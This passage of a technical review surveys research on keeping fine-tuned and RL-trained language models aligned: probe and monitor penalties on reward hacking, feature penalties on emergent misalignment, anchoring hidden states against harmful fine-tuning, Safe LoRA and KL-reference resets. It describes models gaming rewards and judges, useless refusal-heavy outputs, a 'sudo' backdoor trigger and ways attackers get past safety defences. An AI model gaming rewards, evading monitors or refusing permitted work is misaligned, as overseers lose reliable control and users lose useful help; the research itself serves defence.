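The probe runs produced at most three hacks each, out of roughly 51,000 answers. This is a strong result for the penalty, but weak evidence that the probe was better than the simulated monitor, because the 15% average reflects a single run in which hacking became common. That didn't happen in any other penalty run, including those with a simulated monitor that was 70% accurate and a language-model judge that was right about half the time.

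The reward arithmetic explains how a monitor that is right 90% of the time can fail. An accepted answer earned 3.5 points, of which 0.5 was for correct formatting. A hack that the monitor caught kept only the 0.5. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks, the average hack earned:

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5, so on problems the model couldn't solve, hacking still earned more reward on average than an honest failure. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points would lower the average hack's reward to −0.1. With these numbers, any penalty above 3.33 makes hacking worse than an honest failure. But a larger penalty also punishes honest answers more when the monitor flags them by mistake.

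Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference between missed hacks and false alarms. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks, and its penalty still gave some protection. Its false alarms led to models that solved fewer problems. The researchers also suggest that the probe may have responded to early signs of hacking that its training labels didn't count as hacks.

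This experiment fits only partly into the comparison of designs because the researchers don't say whether the probe read the policy's activations or the original model's during training. They fitted the probe on the original model and did not differentiate through the probe. The result supports using a probe as a reward without a gradient, but it can't show whether a frozen copy was needed.

The same probe was less reliable when the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them, and the model learned to hack in one of three runs. During that run, the probe became less accurate and eventually removed more than half of all answers. After that, most of the answers left in each update were hacks it had missed. Unlike a penalty, discarding a hack also gives the model no reason to avoid it.

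### Fixed features and longer training

Developers can also penalize particular features inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used one to limit emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts behaving badly elsewhere. Its main example was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice.

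They compared the original model with a misaligned version to find features that had changed. They kept 20 that could cause misalignment when strengthened in the original and reduce it when reversed in the misaligned version. During fine-tuning, they penalized only changes in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is:

$$\max\big(0,\;z_\theta-z_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)^2$$

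Here z is the feature's activation in either the policy or the frozen original, on the same text. If the original's activation is 2, the penalty is 1 when the policy's activation is 3, 4 when it is 4, and zero when it is 1. The frozen copy supplies the comparison value, but the penalty is computed from the policy's own activations, and its gradient flows through them.

After one pass through the data, misalignment on unrelated questions was 40% without the penalty and 2.8% with a strong one, which also made 12% of answers incoherent. When the researchers also froze every layer after the penalized one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence.

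Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared the method with preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the weights less toward that trait. Across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code, penalizing the features reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did at the same performance on the training task. It also did better than a KL penalty.

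The penalty worked for a single pass through the data, but misalignment gradually returned with further passes, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. Tests suggest that the 20 features did not cover every source of misalignment in the penalized layer. Adding newly discovered features to the list kept misalignment lower in a repeat of the longer run.

A gradient through the policy's activations does less damage when the penalty doesn't ask the concept to disappear. Fel and colleagues penalized a model's use of a concept during preference training:

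$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((h\cdot v)\,(\nabla_h s\cdot v)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction for sycophancy and s is the model's preference for one answer over another. The penalty is the product of two factors. The first measures how strongly sycophancy is present in h, and the second measures how much it affects s. If the first is 2 and the second is 0.5, the penalty is 1. If the second drops to zero, so does the penalty, even if the first is still 2.

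On OLMo 3 7B, an open model, this kept sycophancy close to its level before preference training while preserving nearly all the benchmark gains. The original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93, and a new linear probe detected sycophancy perfectly. The model could also satisfy this penalty by reducing the first factor, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working.

### High scores without the intended result

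A frozen copy preserves the meaning of the measurement, but the measurement may still be a poor guide to what developers want. In longer runs with the frozen-copy harmfulness reward, Fel and colleagues found that answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals. These answers were correctly scored as harmless, but they were useless. The policy had learned to produce text that satisfied an incomplete reward, as policies also do when trained against reward models.

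The problem can appear even without training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used sparse-autoencoder features from Octo-Base, a model that controls robots, to choose between actions in a simulator. The features had looked promising because they varied with the task and with its outcome in a small pilot. The selected actions had much higher feature scores than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random selection. The unmodified model succeeded in all four.

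The model's weights never changed in this experiment, so a shift in how it represented the task can't explain the failure. The features could be associated with success without reliably indicating which action would lead to it. Four episodes are too few to measure the size of the effect, but they give no sign that the higher scores helped.

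## Do limits on weights and hidden states hold?

Limiting how far a model's weights or hidden states can move from their starting values has mostly failed to stop harmful fine-tuning. One exception is a method that holds the final hidden state in place on a few dangerous prompts. It kept harmful answers near 6% in tests where ordinary fine-tuning produced about 70%, but those tests cover only harms that a safe model already refuses. When narrow bad training causes wider misbehaviour, penalties on the output distribution and changes to the training data have usually worked better than these limits.

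### Distance from the starting weights

The simplest limit penalizes the squared distance between the current weights θ and the starting weights θ₀:

$$\Omega(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended this penalty as the standard baseline for adapting an image classifier to a new task, because it preserved features that the network had learned on the original one. It treats all weights alike, although some matter far more than others. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, weighted each one by its importance to the old task, a method they call elastic weight consolidation:

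$$\Omega(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

F_i, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the outputs with respect to weight i. Near a minimum of the loss, it measures how steeply the loss curves upward as that weight moves. If F_i is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, moving each by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.05 for the first and 0.0005 for the second.

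Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on a series of tasks. Each task used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Without a penalty, the network forgot the earlier tasks. The uniform penalty reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task well. With importance weights, the network learned new tasks and kept the old ones.

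Many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so a good solution to a new task can be expected to lie near the original weights. If the new task is harmful, this redundancy is a problem, because a harmful setting may also lie nearby. Importance weights help only as far as the developers' data show which of the network's weights matter. A weight that has no effect on the sampled refusals gets an importance value, F, near zero and can move freely, even if the model needs it to refuse other requests.

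### Stress tests of distance and drift

In the test where harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a uniform penalty and a coefficient of 0.01. The distance from the starting weights levelled off near 0.9, but weights can keep moving at a constant distance. If two weights start at (0, 0), the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are equally far from the start but 1.27 apart, and the weights can move between them along a circle without changing the penalty. With millions of trainable weights, the circle becomes a sphere with a vast number of directions to move in. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves the weights in such directions until they reach values that satisfy the limit and restore the harmful behaviour.

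But the penalty in this test was weak. At a distance of 0.9, it added less than 0.01 to the training loss, so a much larger coefficient might have kept the model safe. Harmless fine-tuning moved the weights more than twice as far, but that run had no penalty, and the model might have learned the task within a tighter limit.

Limits on hidden-state drift compare the two models' internal vectors on the same text:

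$$\Omega(\theta)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_{\ell,t}(\theta)-h_{\ell,t}(\theta_0)\big\|^2$$

Here ℓ is the layer and t is the token. In the second stress test, Lu and colleagues penalized drift at every layer with a coefficient of 0.5. Between step 120 and step 480, the average drift stayed near 35 while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Harmless fine-tuning, again without a penalty, produced more drift.

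They give the same explanation, that many internal configurations satisfy the limit. Also, if refusal depends mainly on a few hidden states near the end of the prompt, those states can change a great deal without adding much to a total over all layers and tokens.

### Anchoring the final hidden state

The remedy that Lu and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning measures drift at only one point, the final hidden state of the last prompt token, and only on K dangerous prompts:

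$$\Omega(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|h_{\text{final}}(x_k;\theta)-h_{\text{final}}(x_k;\theta_0)\big\|^2$$

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks: classifying sentiment, classifying news, solving mathematics problems and following general instructions. One training example in ten was harmful. A moderation model then judged the answers to 1,000 harmful requests that had not appeared in training. Lu and colleagues compared the anchor with four earlier defences:

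| Method | What it restricts | Harmful answers | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 70.70% | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | Sensitivity to hidden-state drift | 62.53% | 73.34 |
| Booster | Harmful gradient directions | 62.33% | 73.66 |
| Lisa | Distance from the safe weights | 52.45% | 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | Probabilities of the first few output tokens | 25.10% | 76.04 |
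| Final-state anchor | Final hidden state on eight prompts | 5.68% | 78.17 |

The anchor's average task score is slightly higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning only because of the instruction-following task, whose test has just 105 questions. On the other three tasks, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Raising the penalty coefficient from 50 to 200 cut harmful answers on the sentiment task from 5.8% to 4.1%, but it also lowered accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 94.6% without a penalty.

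The protection also held when Lu and colleagues varied the harmful share of the training data from 5% to 30%. Harmful answers never exceeded 8.2% on Llama, 6.5% on Qwen2.5-7B or 10.3% on Gemma-1.1-7B. The anchor still worked in a longer run of 50 passes through the data, while with the earlier defences, harmful answers rose above 30% within 10 passes.

A single anchored prompt reduced the rate of harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues repeated this test three times with randomly chosen prompts, so the result doesn't depend on finding an ideal one. Anchoring eight prompts added about 7% overhead to training.

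They also applied the penalty to one layer at a time. With the anchor at layer 2, 76.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 67.8% without an anchor. The figure declined gradually to 55.9% at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. The gradual decline fits Lu and colleagues' account that later layers rebuild what the penalty removed, because a deeper anchor leaves fewer layers to rebuild it.

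Two other differences between layers may contribute. The penalty covers only the last token of the prompt, and any layer after the anchored one can still use the other tokens' states through attention. Hidden states are also usually smaller in early layers, so the same coefficient would give a weaker penalty there. Neither difference explains the result at layer 30, where most answers were still harmful with only two layers remaining. However, a test that rescaled the penalty for each layer would be more convincing.

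### How far the refusal anchor reaches

The penalty directly protects only the first word of an answer, so an attacker who knew about the anchor could train the model on answers that open with a refusal and then give the forbidden instructions. Lu and colleagues did not test this attack.

In their closest test, the training data contained a hidden trigger. Half of the harmful requests ended in "sudo" and came with harmful answers, while the other half had no trigger and came with refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests without the trigger and 65.7% of requests with it. With the anchor, the figures were 1.8% and 4.7%. None of the candidate prompts for the anchor contained the trigger, so the protection extended to prompts that differed from the anchored ones.

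The anchor requires a model that already refuses, and it may also preserve some refusals that a developer wants to change. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model to discuss lethal drug doses with its staff, and the hidden states for those questions could be close to the anchored ones. The four tasks in the experiments are too different from dangerous requests to reveal this interference.

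No independent replication appears to have been published so far. A study of ordinary forgetting gives some separate support for choosing the final layer. Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, prove that if two models share the same output layer, the difference in their average loss satisfies:

$$|\text{loss}(\theta)-\text{loss}(\theta_0)|\;\le\;K_{\text{feat}}\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|h_j(\theta)-h_j(\theta_0)\|^2}$$

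The sum runs over the final hidden states of all n scored tokens, and K_feat is the largest distance between any two token vectors in the output layer. The bound holds no matter how the earlier weights have changed, but it is very loose. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it was 137 nats, while the actual difference was 0.14.

Lin and Sun then fine-tuned the same model on factual questions while penalizing changes in the geometry of its final hidden states on 32 reference texts. Its loss on five unrelated benchmarks changed by an average of 0.84 nats without the penalty and 0.68 with it. In a separate comparison, the change was 0.75 with elastic weight consolidation and 0.76 with the uniform weight penalty.

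A penalty on final states therefore did better than penalties on weights here too, but the benefit was modest compared with the near-total protection of refusals. This is probably because general knowledge doesn't share a common final state the way dangerous requests do, and 32 texts cannot represent all of it.

### Projecting updates onto a trusted subspace

Another approach restricts the direction of an update instead of its size. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, apply it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction ΔW for each chosen weight matrix. They take a base model and its safety-trained chat version, and subtract one set of weights from the other to get V. After fine-tuning, they project the correction onto the space spanned by the columns of V:

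$$\Delta W'=V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}\,\Delta W$$

Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with ΔW′ only in layers where the two point in sufficiently different directions. It edits the weights once after training rather than adding a penalty during training, so an ordinary customer's training run never adapts to it. Hsu and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the method might still find a way around it.

The exact formula leaves ΔW unchanged if V is a square matrix of full rank, because its columns then span the whole space. Hsu and colleagues mainly use a faster approximation that multiplies ΔW by VVᵀ and divides by the size of V. This version shrinks ΔW most in the directions that safety training changed least.

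Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 1.06 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Projecting every layer brought the score back to 1.06. The projection also returned the model's general chat score to 6.34, close to the original 6.31, so it may simply have removed most of what the model had learned from those examples.

A better test mixes those 100 examples with 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries. Projecting about 11% of the layers cut harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summary quality score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. The original model scored 34%, so the projected model kept nearly all of the improvement.

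Safe LoRA assumes that V is specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, and kept only the part of a later update that lay along them. Restricting updates to these directions, rather than to random ones, made training more effective on both mathematics and harmful answers.

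In one case, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples:

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| Half, in random directions | 64% | 1.57 |
| Half, in the main safety-training directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 |

Keeping more of the update raised both scores, and choosing the supposedly safe directions did not prevent the rise in harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues also found no single layer that separated the two effects. These results make it doubtful that Safe LoRA's better results on summaries come from a general safety subspace. They may depend on the task or on which layers the method selects.

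Ponkshe and colleagues also found that hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts span overlapping subspaces. Harmful prompts could still form a cluster, because the measure compares the subspaces that the states span, not the states' positions within them. For example, if harmful prompts produce the state (2, 0) and harmless ones produce (−2, 0), both groups span the same line, yet a probe can separate them perfectly.

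### Trusted directions and reward hacking

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a preliminary study, used a similar projection during reinforcement learning. They first trained the model for a few steps on clean examples and found the K main output directions in which each weight matrix had changed. During reinforcement learning, they replaced every gradient G with:

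$$G'=U\Lambda U^{\top}G$$

The columns of U are the K trusted directions, and Λ weights each one by how much the clean training used it. The idea came from comparing a normal run with one that learned to hack. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of weight change stayed fairly constant in the normal run, with a similarity of around 0.8, compared with about 0.2 lower in the hacking run.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with mathematics problems whose prompts contained an exploitable loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps as the model learned to use the loophole. The true reward comes from problems without it:

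| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With one trusted direction, the proxy reward had not reached the hacking level after 400 steps. With five or ten, it reached that level after about 200 steps. The last column of the table covers two passes, which the batch sizes imply take roughly 190 steps, so it ends just before step 200.

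There is also a theoretical reason to expect a delay rather than permanent protection. With K = 1, every update has the form ubᵀ, where u is the trusted direction and training can choose b freely. Lu and colleagues restored harmful behaviour in random slices with a similar structure, in which the input direction was fixed and the output side was free. By the same argument, unless u lies in the null space of the transposed hacking gradient, some update along u makes hacking more likely.

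Deng and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of stabilizing training, but not with restricting training to a random subspace of the same size. That control matters because any narrow subspace might slow the discovery of a loophole. The higher peaks in true reward suggest that the trusted directions are useful for mathematics, but a random control would show whether they also resist hacking better than random ones.

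### Comparisons on emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared a drift limit with a KL penalty and several other defences. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. A good defence in this experiment keeps the bad behaviour from spreading to general questions but still lets the model learn what is in the training data, even when that is narrowly bad advice. The table averages their results over the four datasets, with one run for each:

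| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Limit on hidden-state drift | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| The original model's own answers mixed into the data | 1.9% | 36.6% |
| Selected safe answers mixed into the data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The drift limit, LDIFS, applied to every fifth layer and made almost no difference at any coefficient from 0.01 to 1. It also left learning in the training domain unchanged, so even the largest coefficient may have been too weak to restrain the model. This result is therefore weaker evidence against drift limits than the stress test by Lu and colleagues, where the drift stayed nearly constant.

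The KL penalty worked, but it also interfered with learning. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning data, so it counteracted whatever that data taught. In a test with arithmetic symbols that had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model with the KL penalty stayed at 0% or 1%.

The penalty's formula does not predict such a complete failure. At the experiment's coefficient of 0.1, the optimal model would still give a required token a probability of about 90%, even if the original model gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000. This assumes the software averages the loss and the penalty in the same way. The single pass through the data may have been too short for the model to get close to that optimum. The KL penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, another unfamiliar task.

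The best defence in this comparison was to add ordinary safe answers to the training data rather than use a penalty. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers that misaligned models predicted much less well than aligned models did, removed refusals, and added the rest at 5% of the size of the training data. Misalignment spread even less with preventative steering, but steering made learning in the training domain harder, and in a reinforcement learning test it stopped the model from improving at mathematics.

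In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues computed the KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of good behaviour instead of on the fine-tuning data. This penalized changes on those examples without directly penalizing learning of the new task. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and measured how much alignment each method preserved for a given amount of learning. The KL penalty and Direct Preference Optimization had the best trade-offs between the two, and Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods they plotted. Simply mixing the good examples into the fine-tuning data did not help, and slightly reduced alignment on general questions.

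Internal limits did better in their second experiment. They taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user's proposed answer was always right, so the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Holding hidden states close to the original model's on a separate set of examples worked well, as did the KL penalty. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that would affect those examples, gave the best trade-off. The uncertainty was large even with six training runs per method, so the ranking may not hold.

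Safe LoRA performed poorly in this experiment too. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the difference between a base model and its chat version captures behaviours such as refusal but not resistance to flattery, which chat training may even weaken.

The examples mattered as much as the method. Corrections of false claims about capital cities did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors; only examples about divisors did. In a simpler experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model rules for several categories of words, then reversed the rule for one category. The model forgot the original rules for all the other categories. Adding one word from another category usually restored the rule for that word and little else, but adding five words from a category often helped in other categories too.

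## Should the anchor be frozen, updated or dropped?

A frozen anchor becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the text the anchor was built on. Updating the anchor keeps it relevant, but also lets the policy's behaviour influence the anchor that is meant to restrain it. No option has worked best in every setting. Dropping the KL penalty has worked when an exact checker supplies the reward, but it has led to collapse when a language model acts as judge. With learned rewards, updating the reference model or retraining the reward model has usually worked better than keeping both frozen, though only in tests on fairly small models.

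### Resetting the reference model

A KL penalty from a fixed reference model grows as the policy learns, because learning moves the policy away from the reference. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, this causes training on automatically checked tasks to stall after a few hundred steps. ProRL, a method from 2025, therefore uses occasional reference resets, which replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy and clear the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

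*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes using resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles in a series of runs. Scores rose during the first run, then became unstable and fell. After a reset, with all other settings unchanged, they rose again. This recovery is the best evidence for resets, since later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples. In the third run, for example, the model began repeating its answers without ending them, so the team penalized answers that didn't end properly. Average scores eventually rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

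At the report's β of 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01 points, so it is surprising that the KL term could come to dominate training. The k3 estimator may be responsible. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.00001 and the reference model gives 0.5, k3 for that token is about 50,000, and the penalty is about 5 points even at this β. This would be consistent with the sudden spikes in the KL term that the report mentions.

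Resets also weaken the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum, every reset multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so the policy after k rounds is the one that a fixed reference model would give with a coefficient of β/k. The table applies this to the earlier one-in-10,000 hack, with β = 0.5:

| Rounds | Equivalent β without resets | Hack rate | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
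|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 3.9% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 23% | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 69% | 0.47 | 5.7 |

A developer who measured only the distance from the latest reference model would never measure a distance as large as half a nat, even as the hack became the usual output. Developers who reset the reference model should therefore keep the original model and measure the distance from it too.

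### Penalizing only suspicious outputs

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, combined resets with a more selective penalty for image models. They reasoned that an output needs restraint only if the proxy reward overrates it, so penalizing every output slows learning for no benefit. Their method works in four steps:

1. Score each image in a batch with the proxy reward and with two other frozen reward models that don't supply the training reward.
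2. Calculate the share of the batch that the image beats on each score. Its uncertainty is its share under the proxy minus its average share under the other two.
3. Apply the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch.
4. Reset the reference model when the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps.

For example, an image that beats 95% of its batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores has an uncertainty of 0.70. An image that beats 95% on the proxy and 85% and 90% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.075 and would probably escape the penalty. GARDO also gives more credit to good images that differ from others made for the same prompt.

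He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps to put the right objects in its images. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training, measured quality:

| Training | Object accuracy | HPSv3 score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63% | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 95% | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image, fixed reference | 81% | 10.17 | 21.7 |
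| GARDO without extra credit for diversity | 95% | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Full GARDO | 95% | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as well as the unpenalized policy and lost much less quality. But the fixed penalty preserved quality better than GARDO did, and the earlier Flow-GRPO experiments suggest it would have reached a high task score with more training. GARDO's advantage over the fixed penalty may therefore be mostly speed. The comparison changes the gate and the moving reference together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

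A test on new object counts gives a better reason to loosen the penalty. After training on images with one to nine objects, GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time. The starting model did so 1% of the time, the unpenalized policy 28%, and policies with a fixed KL penalty 9% or 27%, depending on the penalty's strength. Tying the policy to a reference model that almost never produces a correct answer makes that answer harder to learn. However, the gate also depends on frozen reward models, and it cannot flag an image that all three wrongly score highly.

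### Reweighting old preference labels

Developers can also update the reward model. The most direct way is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs, but that is slow and expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons instead, giving more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the weight is:

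$$w(a,b)=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(b\mid x)}$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write response a and half as likely to write response b, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With enough data, a reward model trained this way converges to the best one available for the current policy, whereas an ordinary reward model converges to the best one for the starting policy.

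The amount of data matters greatly. Suppose 100,000 comparisons come from a model that produces a hack once in 10,000 answers. About 20 comparisons would include it. If the policy now hacks half the time, those comparisons get weights in the thousands, and a few mistaken labels could decide how the new reward model scores the hack. The researchers keep the weights from varying this much by raising them to the power of 0.001. This flattens them drastically, since a pair that has become a billion times less likely still gets a weight of 0.98.

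One study retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples and moved the KL reference to the current policy each time. A gold reward model stood in for human preferences. On summaries of Reddit posts, three rounds of this gave four models win rates against reference summaries that were 9 to 28 percentage points higher than training against a frozen reward model did. On a chatbot task, the gain was about 3 points.

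A breakdown for one of the summarization models suggests that most of the benefit came from moving the reference:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward model and reference | 59.6% |
| Frozen reward model, moving reference | 67.5% |
| Reweighted reward model, moving reference, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Reweighted reward model, moving reference, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. These figures come from a single random seed, but they are consistent with the calculated weights, which are nearly equal at that exponent.

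### A reward model that reads the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, combines the policy's last-layer hidden states for each answer with the reward model's own representation of the text. The text representation gets almost all the weight early in training, and the hidden states gain influence later. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats them as a preferred and a rejected answer, and trains the reward model on these pairs. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores. Only a small part of the reward model is trained, which limits the computation needed.

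The researchers compared several reward models using RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others for the same prompt:

| Reward model | Chat win rate, adjusted for length | Summarization win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Retrained on its own rankings, text only | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |
| R2M without retraining | 24.4% | 50.6% |

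The hidden states carried useful information, since replacing them with random noise cut the chat win rate to 25.4%. On a separate test set, R2M's reward model matched about 78% of preference labels, compared with 72% for the frozen one.

But R2M uses no new labels, so nothing outside it corrects its mistakes. If the reward model ranks a hack highest, the hack becomes the preferred answer and the next update raises its score further. This kind of harm may explain the second row of the table, where retraining the reward model on its own rankings made it less useful for summarization than leaving it frozen. R2M also takes the policy's activations as input, and these drift during training. The separate test used standard preference data, so it can't show whether the reward model still correctly scores the unusual text that a policy writes after long optimization.

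### Alignment collapse

New labels don't guarantee safety either. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses training that alternates between improving the policy and retraining the reward model on labelled outputs from that policy. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. New labels correct those ratings, but by then the policy has moved to other outputs for which the reward model has little data. Alignment collapse occurs when this cycle settles into bad behaviour.

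They trace the problem to a missing term in the policy's gradient. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed during each round, although the policy's outputs will change it. A policy that took this effect into account would maximize:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\;I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

The vector I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters if its training data gave this answer slightly more weight. The vector ḡ is the direction in which changing those parameters would most increase the policy's average reward. Their inner product estimates how much the answer would raise or lower future rewards. Calculating I exactly is too expensive for a large model, so the researchers use a simpler correction:

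$$-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Here U is the true reward, φ stands for the reward model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the correction. If the reward model gives an answer 5 but its true reward is 2, and γ times the squared gradient is 0.5, the correction is −1.5 and the policy receives 3.5. An underrated answer gets a bonus. This requires knowing U, and a developer who knew U could train on it directly. A more practical version estimates the error from the latest change in the reward model's score, on the grounds that a score that has just fallen was probably too high.

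The evidence for collapse comes from toy problems. In one, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the reward model was a small network trained on the latest 50 labelled samples. The policy approached the best point and then drifted away. Collapse largely disappeared when the network had 256 units per layer instead of 32. Keeping every past sample also brought the policy close to the best point. These results support using a large enough reward model and keeping all old labels more than they support freezing the reward model.

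Gauthier and colleagues also tested their correction on Llama-3.2-1B. On 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, a judge preferred the version with access to U over ordinary iterative training in 63% of decided comparisons, and the practical version in 55%. The true reward in this test was the probability that a frozen copy of the same model gave to the text, which is a poor stand-in for human judgment. The researchers did not compare either version with a frozen reward model, so the test shows that the correction can help, but not that retraining does harm in language models.

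### Dropping the KL penalty

Some developers now train without a reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from 2025, left out the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi K2 kept it for stability. The case for leaving it out is that reasoning models have to move far from where they started, and that an exact checker is harder to fool than a reward model. *Scaling Up RL* argues that this case applies mainly to base models that haven't yet learned from worked examples. The NVIDIA team behind that paper started with a model that could already reason coherently and found that a small penalty still helped.

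Runs without a KL penalty usually keep clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor before the policy samples new answers. Clipping makes training steadier, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total, because each round's limit is measured from the latest policy. With NVIDIA's settings, clipping encourages a rise of at most 40% per round, but 25 such rises in a row would take a token's probability from 0.01% to 45%.

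Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems with and without a KL penalty. With a rule-based reward and no penalty, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 72.9%, slightly better than with the penalty. They then replaced the rule with a language-model judge of the same size. Accuracy reached 55.5% with the penalty but fell to 1.9% without it, even though the judge was given the right answer to every problem. In a similar run, a smaller model fooled the judge with stray brackets and invented formatting tags.

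An exact checker also gives no protection if it accepts wrong answers, but the filter result showed that a KL penalty would not remove those answers either.

### Favouring flat regions of the reward

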